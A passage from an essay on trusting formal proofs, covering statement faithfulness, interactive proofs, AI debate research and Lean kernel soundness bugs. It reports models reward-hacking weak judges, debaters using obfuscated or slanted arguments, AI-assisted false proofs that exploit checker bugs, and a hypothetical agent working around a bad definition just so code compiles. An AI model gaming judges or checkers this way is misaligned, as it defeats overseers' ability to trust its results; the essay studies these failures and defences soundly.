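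For example, suppose that Q is "does this program sort lists?" One person writes S, "each item in the output is no greater than the next". Another writes S′, "no item in the output is greater than any later item". The two are equivalent, and a kernel will confirm it. But both are true of a program that always returns an empty list. Neither person required the output to contain the same items as the input, and the proof of equivalence cannot reveal an omission that S and S′ share.

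The regress means that judgment cannot be removed altogether, but it doesn't make proofs useless. It ends as soon as a competent person reads S and understands it, and nothing in the argument implies that this person will usually be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only positive integers, addition, powers and equality, so a reader can inspect its formal statement quickly. Mathematicians who don't use computers need the same kind of judgment to decide whether a theorem answers their question. Maurer had already accepted this in 1979, when he wrote that a proof of correctness has a formal part and an informal part, and that neither is valid without the other.

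Kallel and El Louadi go further and claim that nobody could mechanize this judgment, even in principle. The regress shows only that no proof can settle faithfulness, because a proof can only relate formal sentences to each other. A language model, like a person, can read an informal question and a formal statement and give an opinion on whether they agree. Its opinion would have none of the guarantees of a kernel's check, and we could judge how far to trust it only from evidence of the model's past accuracy.

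Kallel and El Louadi measured how much judgment is left over in practice for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026.

| Material in OpenAI's August 2026 release | Amount |
|---|---|
| Proofs, which the kernel checks | 20.6 MB |
| Statements, which a person must judge | 55.6 KB |
| Ratio of proofs to statements | 379 to 1 |
| New definitions in the statements | 218 |

Separating the statements from the proofs saved readers an enormous amount of work. The remaining work was hard because the statements often include new definitions of standard notions instead of using Mathlib's, and a specialist has to compare each one with the usual meaning. OpenAI's records list the reviewers as AI agents. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still arguing over whether one of the ten results was what it was claimed to be.

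Kallel and El Louadi expect such backlogs to grow. A laboratory can produce claims at a rate equal to its budget divided by g, the cost of generating one claim. Experts can audit claims at a rate of H/a, where H is the hours qualified readers have available and a is the hours one audit takes. AI is pushing g towards zero, but H is not rising and a is not falling to a comparable degree. OpenAI reported computing costs of less than $2,000 per problem, though it did not say how many problems it had tried and abandoned.

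The argument depends on H and a staying roughly where they are, but Kallel and El Louadi grant that mathematicians are becoming more fluent in formal languages over the decades. They also recommend using library definitions wherever these exist, which would reduce a considerably. Their evidence is two episodes involving one company. Still, the arithmetic holds as long as companies can add computers faster than universities can train specialists.

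### Correct but not understood

Asperti and colleagues accepted that mathematics is a social activity and saw no conflict between this and formal proof. They noted that since Euclid, proofs have served both to certify that a theorem is true and to explain why. Computers can do the certifying while people look for explanations. This division of labour seemed sensible in 2009, because somebody had to understand a theorem quite well before they could formalize it. AI systems can now produce a formal proof before anyone can explain why the theorem is true.

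In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who works on the study of art, and Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, consider what would then be missing. They begin with what they call smell, the impression experienced mathematicians form of an argument long before they have checked its steps. A good argument has a causal narrative, which shows the reader which parts contributed most, which were new and which were routine. The narrative also makes a proof robust. One misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but someone can probably repair it if the strategy is clear.

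Klowden and Tao describe a "penumbra" of reasoning around the deductive core of a proof, about why the argument works, whether it extends to other settings and how one might reconstruct it. People tend to supply this reasoning as they write. An AI system trained only to produce formally correct proofs is not rewarded for including it, and may produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose verified solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad contained redundant and inexplicable steps. They fear that a large number of papers will be correct and new but build no intuition in anyone.

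Another result from 2026 shows what readers can add. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Kallel and El Louadi, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof the same day, which they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work in other areas. One of them, Will Sawin, soon supplied an explicit constant that the original lacked. De Millo and colleagues described a very similar process for theorems that people come to believe.

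The loss of understanding matters less for a compiler. Its users want correct machine code and don't need to know why its register assignment method works. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true at least as much as whether it is true, so the argument about readers is stronger for mathematics than for programming, where De Millo and colleagues applied it. However, programmers do need the explanation when they have to change the program.

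Proofs without readers may also be hard to reuse. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a Lean proof that connects the Monster, an enormous symmetry group, with a function from the theory of elliptic curves. The connection explains why 196,884, which occurs in the function, is one more than 196,883, a number associated with the Monster. Most of the work already existed in two large libraries, but they used incompatible versions of Lean and Mathlib and defined one of the central objects differently. Guu's project had to move one library to newer versions, translate between the two definitions and prove that the translation preserved the object's structure.

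Lean accepted the result, but Guu reports that gaps seemed to remain everywhere. Someone still has to judge whether the definitions on each side match what mathematicians mean, and judge again whenever either library changes. Later users can't repeat all this work, so they have to trust the maintainers. If the maintainers skip it because the code compiles, the library accumulates what Guu calls semantic debt, as new results depend on definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. Guu doesn't think this makes formal libraries useless. But people have to be able to reuse them reliably before they can learn from them and build on them, as Tao hopes.

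Guu gives the example of a library that defines IsPrime to mean "prime and greater than 3". The library can then include a proof that every IsPrime number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, which is false of the primes 2 and 3. De Millo and colleagues thought that using a theorem tests it, and using this one might expose the faulty definition. A mathematician who tried to apply the result to 3 would find that Lean would not accept 3 as prime, and would check the definition. An AI agent whose only goal was a file that compiles might work around the problem and leave the definition unchanged.

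## The case that other fields need checks of a different kind

Supporters of the third view accept that a formal proof is the best way to check a theorem. But they think a proof deserves trust because anyone making a false claim would be caught, and that other procedures can catch false claims too. Scientists repeat one another's experiments, doctors assign treatments at random, and tournament organisers use scoring rules that give forecasters the best expected score for reporting the probabilities they believe. None of these produces a document that a stranger could check line by line. For some mathematical claims, though, computer scientists have proved that a reader can be about as sure without one.

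### Two graphs that are not the same

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same up to relabelling if we can rename the points of one so that its lines match those of the other. Suppose one graph has six points in a single ring and the other has six points in two separate triangles. Both have six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but no renaming turns one into the other, because we can follow lines from any point to any other in the ring but not in the two triangles.

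If two graphs are the same, a renaming of the points that turns one into the other is a certificate. Certifying that they differ is harder. Trying every renaming takes 720 attempts for six points and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for fifty. The ring and the triangles allow a shortcut, but Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson noted in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991) that nobody knew of short certificates that would work for every pair. They showed that an exchange of messages, called an interactive proof, could be used instead. The prover, who claims that the graphs differ, may have unlimited computing power and may be lying, while the verifier has an ordinary computer.

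1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels on its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which graph it came from.
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. If it is right, they repeat the steps with a new coin flip and a new shuffle.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, so a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same up to relabelling, the copy could equally well have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power has to guess and is right half the time. A false claim therefore passes twenty rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

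Interactive proofs rely on secrecy, randomness and repetition instead of a certificate. A prover who could see the coin would always answer correctly. If the verifier chose by a fixed rule that the prover knew, the prover could prepare the answers, and Goldreich and colleagues note that without random choices, interactive proofs can establish only what ordinary certificates can. The verifier can make the remaining doubt as small as they like by repeating the test, and forty rounds reduce it to less than one in a trillion. The referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof, who were 99% certain, had no similar way to become more certain.

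But the verifier learns only that the graphs differ, not why. The record of the exchange is also useless as proof to anyone else, because a person could fake it without a prover by flipping twenty coins, shuffling the graphs and writing down twenty correct answers. A second reader who doesn't trust the verifier has to question the prover themselves.

### How far interactive proofs reach

Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly those questions that a computer could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation took. Theorists write this as IP = PSPACE. One such question is which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both played perfectly. Nobody could write out the full analysis, but a prover who had somehow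 completed it could convince a sceptic who had only a laptop.

In Shamir's method, the verifier turns the claim into equations between polynomials and tests them at random values. As a simple example, suppose a prover falsely claims that 3 + 5x and 3 + 6x are the same polynomial. They are equal only when x is 0, so a verifier who picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x has a 100 in 101 chance of catching the false claim.

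The PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, applies a related idea to written proofs. The author rewrites the proof in a special code, somewhat longer than the original, in which a false claim causes errors almost everywhere. The verifier reads a fixed number of symbols at random, however long the proof is, and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim with 99% probability. Without this code, someone who read 100 random lines of a 17-million-line proof with one bad line would have about one chance in 170,000 of finding it.

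Both results require a claim with an exact formal meaning. The PCP theorem also requires an ordinary proof of the claim, which somebody has to recode. Shamir's method requires access to every step of the computation, because the verifier has to rewrite the steps as polynomials. A step such as "ask a doctor" has no formula to rewrite. Theorists say a result relativises if it still holds when the computation can consult a black box of this kind, and IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise.

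### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, a person decides which system was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

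Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split the count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and says 15 are in the lower half and 11 in the upper. Bob knows the upper half has only 10, so he disputes that figure. Alice then has to split the upper half in the same way. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and finds no remainder, so Alice loses. For primes up to a trillion, 40 splits would be enough.

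Bob shows the judge where to look, so the judge never has to count the primes or sample lines at random in the hope of finding the bad one. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with an ordinary computer could settle any question in PSPACE. They called this only an analogy, because real debaters make mistakes and the intended judges are people.

Bob can point to a flaw only if he can find it. In 2020, researchers had people debate physics puzzles and learned that finding the flaw was often the hard part. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that the side with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that the honest side could not rebut briefly. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

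Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the problem with another example about primes. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number. Some encryption relies on nobody being able to do that.

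Their solution is to have Bob instead estimate the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then has to pick one claim and argue that his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how far off he was. Bob can be certain that the number isn't prime and still give each claim a 90% chance of being true, as long as he says that exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 points too low. If she splits that range into ten again, he will be off by about one point, so she gets almost no reward for hiding the flaw.

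Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers. (An earlier version of the paper defined one condition wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.) But an honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, which means small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turned out to be wrong, most would still favour the drug, so this argument is stable. An argument that needs every one of a thousand steps is far less stable, and Alice may lose with it even when it is correct. A kernel can easily check such an argument but cannot weigh conflicting studies, so this kind of debate may be most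 useful for weighing conflicting evidence, where formal proof is little help.

### Experiments on debate

The 2018 proposal included a small test with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Two search programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was demanding because the honest program got credit only if it could beat all nine wrong digits. But the programs couldn't lie about the pixels, while people who argue in words can misreport almost anything.

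Early experiments with language used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read, or could read only briefly. They often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, the advantage mostly disappeared. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises later work in which debate did not significantly improve on asking a weak AI judge the question directly. Some of the early success therefore came from showing judges evidence they hadn't seen, not from helping them reason about it.

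The newest experiment with people does not use hidden texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. About half of them had started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Other participants questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate.

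| People's accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individuals, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Small groups, votes weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but readers were still wrong more than four times in ten on questions with two possible answers. The comparison with the single adviser is also weaker than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and finished only nine points ahead. Carro and colleagues got the best results from groups, but they formed those groups by combining individual answers they had already collected, so this isn't independent confirmation.

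AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score, which counts success on right and wrong solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit.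 Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this one is plausible, because a judge who doesn't check an objection has only another opinion to go on.

Debate was originally meant for training, where a model has many chances to discover how to mislead a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its answers. The model soon learned to please the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When a second copy of the model criticised each answer, accuracy peaked higher and then held up.

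| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic also learned to exploit the judge, which gave too much weight to length. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They could detect the problem because they had the correct answers, which people who need debate usually won't have.

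### Whether a judge can stand in for a definition

Someone who holds the second view can object that interactive proofs still need formal definitions. Every question in PSPACE, including whether two graphs differ, is a mathematical question with an exact answer, unlike the question of whether a contract is fair. If a procedure exposes false claims about graphs, that is no evidence that it would work in a field where people disagree over what would make a claim true.

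Researchers on debate reply that only the way the argument is put together needs an exact definition, and that a person can judge the smallest questions. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) credits Irving and Marshall with the requirement that results about oversight relativise, meaning that they still hold when such a box is included. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports a result that meets this requirement. If people could judge every step of a long computation, a suitable debate can settle its outcome with a fixed number of questions to people, however long the computation is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may also need to read very little of the debate. For any question in a class slightly larger than PSPACE, the number of bits the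 judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how a dispute might narrow to a question that a person can answer. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function. The second objects to one step, a library call, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation covers a different version from the one in use. A person can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

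This answers part of the objection well, because nobody had to define "correct program" formally. But the theorems guarantee only that debate reaches the conclusion the judge's own answers support. If people are consistently wrong about the small questions, debate will lead to a wrong conclusion. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out research needs for the UK AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input as a condition for success.

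The oracle's answer also doesn't depend on how the debaters phrase their case, whereas people's answers do. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used slanted rhetoric while the evidence in the story stayed the same. Verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study included only slanted debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical debates may have less effect, but training a system to win debates would also select for rhetoric that sways judges.

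Irving and colleagues had anticipated that people might be poor judges, and suggested taking a majority vote of several. That fits the experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which groups did better. But more judges won't help when they can't observe anything that would settle the dispute. Irving and colleagues give the example of a tossed coin that nobody ever reveals. Two debaters could argue forever about whether it landed heads, and the judge would have no reason to believe either.

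## Can the checking program itself be trusted?

A kernel only compares symbols with rules, so rhetoric can't sway it as it can sway a person judging a debate. But a kernel is a program, and programs contain mistakes. A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug makes a checker useless against a dishonest author, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Anyone who gets a contradiction past a kernel needs only a few more lines to make it accept proofs of both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation.

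The usual remedy is to make correctness depend on only a small amount of code, according to lecture slides for the ITP School (2023), a course on proof assistants. Developers have two main ways of doing this.

### Checking a stored proof

A proof assistant that follows de Bruijn's criterion writes out a complete proof object, which a small program then checks. De Bruijn's own system, Automath, worked this way from the late 1960s, and so do Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Tactics, the programs that search for parts of a proof, don't need to be trusted, because the checker rejects any invalid step they produce.

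Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, considers what someone should do on receiving a file that supposedly proves Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is too long to read, but the recipient can choose or write a simple checker, study its code until convinced that it applies the rules correctly, and run it on the file. They still come to believe the theorem through understanding, as readers of a journal do, but they understand the checker instead of the proof. Pollack offers this as a reply to De Millo and colleagues, and suggests that mathematicians referee checkers and keep a public library of the ones they trust.

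Reading the checker instead of the proofs works only if the checker is short. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, an early theorem prover. Moore said that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them.

Programmers also have to keep the checker separate from the rest of the system. Peano Lab, the small proof assistant for arithmetic, includes an automatic test that fails if the checker imports code from the part that builds proofs. Peano Lab is written in Python, which lets a programmer define an object that counts as equal to anything. Such an object could match any rule, so the checker accepts only objects of the exact types that its own code defines.

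### Guarding the theorems

The computer scientist Robin Milner arrived at a different design because his computer was short of memory. Paulson (2022) recounts in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that Milner's 1972 proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that had little more than one megabyte of memory. Stored proofs soon filled it. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the system carry out each step of a proof but keep only the resulting theorem.

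Nobody can inspect the steps of a proof once they are gone, so the system has to ensure that a theorem can be obtained only by valid steps. Milner did this with an abstract data type, a type whose values only a few designated functions can create. The toy system with axiom schemes K and S would have three such functions.

- `K(A, B)` returns the theorem A → (B → A).
- `S(A, B, C)` returns the theorem (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)).
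- `MP(x, y)` takes two existing theorems. If x has the form A → B and y is A, it returns the theorem B. Otherwise it stops with an error.

The five-line proof of p → p then becomes a single expression:

`MP(MP(S(p, p → p, p), K(p, p → p)), K(p, p))`

The computer runs the inner MP first, which produces line 3 of the original proof. The outer MP then produces p → p, and the computer can discard the earlier lines from memory. A search program may call the three functions millions of times in any order, and everything it gets back will be a real theorem. The programming language does not allow it to take the formula 2 = 5 and label it a theorem. Isabelle and HOL Light, two widely used proof assistants, are built on this design.

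As Paulson acknowledges, however, an LCF system produces no certificate for an independent program to check. A sceptic therefore has to trust the kernel that produced the theorem, and also trust the programming language to stop other code from creating values of the theorem type. With a stored proof, someone who trusts neither the author nor the author's software can write their own checker, even years later. Pollack suggests combining the two designs by writing the simple checker in the LCF style, so that very few of its lines are critical.

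### What a reader still has to trust

Neither design eliminates the trusted base. *Trust*, a guide for users of Lean, reproduces a list of its components by Mario Carneiro, who has written an alternative checker. The main items for an exported and checked proof, with one addition from Pollack, are as follows.

- The logic. If Lean's rules were inconsistent, even a perfect kernel would accept contradictions. Logicians know that the rules are consistent provided standard set theory remains consistent when one adds infinitely many enormous sets called inaccessible cardinals. Few mathematicians doubt this, but by a theorem of Gödel's, that enlarged set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.
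- The kernel's code, which may fail to apply the rules correctly.
- The compiler that turned this code into machine instructions, and any libraries the code uses, such as one for arithmetic with very large numbers.
- The operating system and the hardware.
- The software that displays the theorem. The kernel works on an internal form of the statement, and Pollack warns that its verdict means little to a reader who sees something different on the screen.

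People can verify some of these layers too. Pollack describes a 1989 project by four researchers, including Bevier and Young, who had answered Fetzer. They treated a computer as a stack of layers, from the programming language down to the hardware, so that one can prove each layer correct by assuming the layer below it is correct. The bottom layer is still a model of a physical machine, so Fetzer's objection applies there.

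In practice, Pollack worried less about the layers beneath the checker, such as the compiler and processor, than about the checker itself. Many people use the same compilers and processors and would notice most errors, and anyone can repeat a check on a different platform. He found it unbelievable that independent platforms would give the same wrong result by chance. But a mistake in the checker's own code would recur on every platform.

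### The soundness bugs of 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it had no gaps marked `sorry`. Both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

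The disproof was invalid because it exploited bugs in both checkers. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the official kernel had omitted a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted an unrelated one. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records that they released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so the disproof passed only an older version of nanoda.

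Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. Other discoveries that summer support his explanation. Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). A later release fixed several more, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of these using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent produced two distinct false proofs from it.

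| Date of fix | Kind of error | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check, which only hostile code running alongside the kernel could exploit | The recommended procedure for suspicious proofs was unaffected |
| 28 July | Missing check on one kind of definition | An older nanoda accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug |
| 21 August | The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda rejected both false proofs |
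| 21 August | Some expressions were wrongly classified as not being propositions | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | Memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs | Nanoda was unaffected |
| 21 August | Errors in old versions of an arithmetic library | Checkers that do not use the library would catch a false result |

Four of these six errors were in the kernel's own code, where Pollack expected trouble, and two were in the software beneath it. None was a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers note that Lean's usual front end would have caught the faulty input behind the Collatz disproof before it reached the kernel, so people writing ordinary mathematics would not have hit that bug by accident.

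People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Paulson grants in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, his response to the Collatz affair. The question in his title is fair to ask of Lean. The toy system's checker has three rules to get right, whereas Lean's kernel also lets users define new kinds of object, works out the rules for reasoning about them and does arithmetic on large numbers. Each feature is convenient but adds code in which a mistake could let the kernel accept a false proof. The developers have responded partly by adding checks. Since August the kernel has inspected the reasoning rules it generates, and by default it refuses to compute with numbers that would take up more than 128 megabytes.

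### Accidents and adversaries

Hindustan Times explains that having several kernels in different programming languages is reassuring because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This argument is good when errors are accidental. Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a proof that contains an honest mistake. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million, and a third such checker would reduce it to 1 in a billion.

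The probability that both checkers fail is the probability that one fails, multiplied by the probability that the other fails given that the first has. If a programmer copied one checker from the other, the second probability is close to 1 and the extra checker adds almost nothing. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because he had adapted its handling of definitions from the official code. Checkers written separately can also fail together, as when nanoda accepted one of the same false proofs that led to the August fixes.

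An adversary looks for one false proof that every checker will accept. *Trust* compares several checkers to overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, and notes that users rely on the region where all the circles overlap being free of soundness bugs. Checkers can all accept the same false proof even if they have no bug in common, as the Collatz disproof showed by exploiting two unrelated bugs in a single proof.

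Additional checkers therefore protect less against an adversary than against accidental failure. If finding a usable bug in any one checker takes a week, then finding one in each of two checkers takes about two weeks, and in each of three about three. Each checker only adds to the adversary's work, whereas the probabilities of accidental failure are multiplied. This is a simplification, since some bugs can't be combined in one proof and the search may find nothing. But the search also takes less work as AI systems get better at it.

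Defenders can run the same search and keep what they learn. In February 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, had five separate checkers by Breitner's count on the Lean users' forum. By November there were 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, written in languages including Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and assembly. In late November the test included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while nine entries accepted at least one. A perfect score is evidence that a checker avoids known mistakes, but a new kind of mistake could still get through.

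Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and counts unreviewed proofs from AI systems as malicious. This precaution is sensible even when nobody intends to cheat. If developers reward a model whenever a kernel accepts its proof, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained was similarly rewarded for pleasing a weak judge.

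For such cases the guide recommends a tool called comparator.

1. The reader writes the theorem's statement in a file of their own.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Lean files can run programs during compilation, and a hostile one could otherwise take over the machine that is supposed to check it.
3. Comparator exports the proof as plain data.
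4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proof is of the reader's statement, and has the official kernel, an external checker or both check the data.

The reader must still trust the logic, comparator, the sandbox and their own version of the statement, and assume that no false proof can pass all the checkers. The Lean Language Reference notes that some of the 2026 bugs survived the export, so they also affected people who used comparator without an external checker.

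Another defence is to prove that a checker has no soundness bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports the first results for Carneiro's checker, which he wrote in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. He proved parts of it correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug that was then fixed. But a partial proof protects only the parts it covers, and lean4lean still had the July bug in its handling of definitions.

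### Certifying the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, less than four months after the Collatz affair began. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge acknowledged that he did not fully understand some of its methods. The proof was malicious by the definition in Lean's guide, whatever anyone thought of its author, and the volunteers who checked it took the corresponding precautions.

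The Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement the next day. It certifies that the proof meets the four criteria the Xena blog had set out on 12 November.

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted, so nobody had to rely on a version written for the occasion.
2. The library compiles without errors. Besides the dozens of ordinary builds, one rebuild took place on an isolated machine with no network connection, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, and the exported proof matched in every one of its more than 61.5 billion bytes.
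3. The library proves that statement and not some other. Volunteers made a file that contained the statement alone and depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and the comparison feature of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people in other programming languages.

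The checkers worked on an inert export, which contains the proof but no programs, so hostile code hidden in the 175,187 files could not interfere with them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log of the checks. According to the log, as reported in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), nanoda accepted the whole export. The verified theorems include the original hypothesis and its extension to a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Lean4lean also accepted every module, according to Head Topics, although five passed only after a limit on the number of steps was raised. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

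After the events of July, agreement between the official kernel and nanoda would not have been enough. The best evidence comes from con-leche and con-ron, each of which has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. If those correctness proofs are sound, no adversary can find a way to make either checker accept a false proof, however long they search its code. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof too, but the joint statement names only con-leche and con-ron. According to the joint statement, this also answers the worry that Lean's logic might contain a flaw, because the guarantee depends on set theory instead.

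Some program had to check the correctness proofs too, and that program could have a soundness bug. But to exploit this apparent circularity, an adversary would have had to corrupt the correctness proofs as well as the Riemann proof. If the developers of con-leche and con-ron were honest, the remaining danger is an accidental error in their proofs, and using several independent checkers does help against accidents. Compilers and hardware could also fail, but con-leche runs on Lean's own software and con-ron is written in Rust, so a single compiler error is unlikely to have caused both to give a wrong result.

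The number theorist Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. Both claims seem right. A forged proof would have had to get past checkers in several languages, including two with correctness proofs.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two further years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A kernel's acceptance of the proof cannot satisfy any of these conditions. The rules describe the sort of process that De Millo and colleagues had in mind, and Rubinstein has already helped to begin it by releasing a draft explanation of the proof's methods. The two years may also help with the checking. The proof is a stored file, so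 anyone who finds a new soundness bug can correct the affected checkers and rerun them on the same 61.5 billion bytes.

### Kernels outside mathematics

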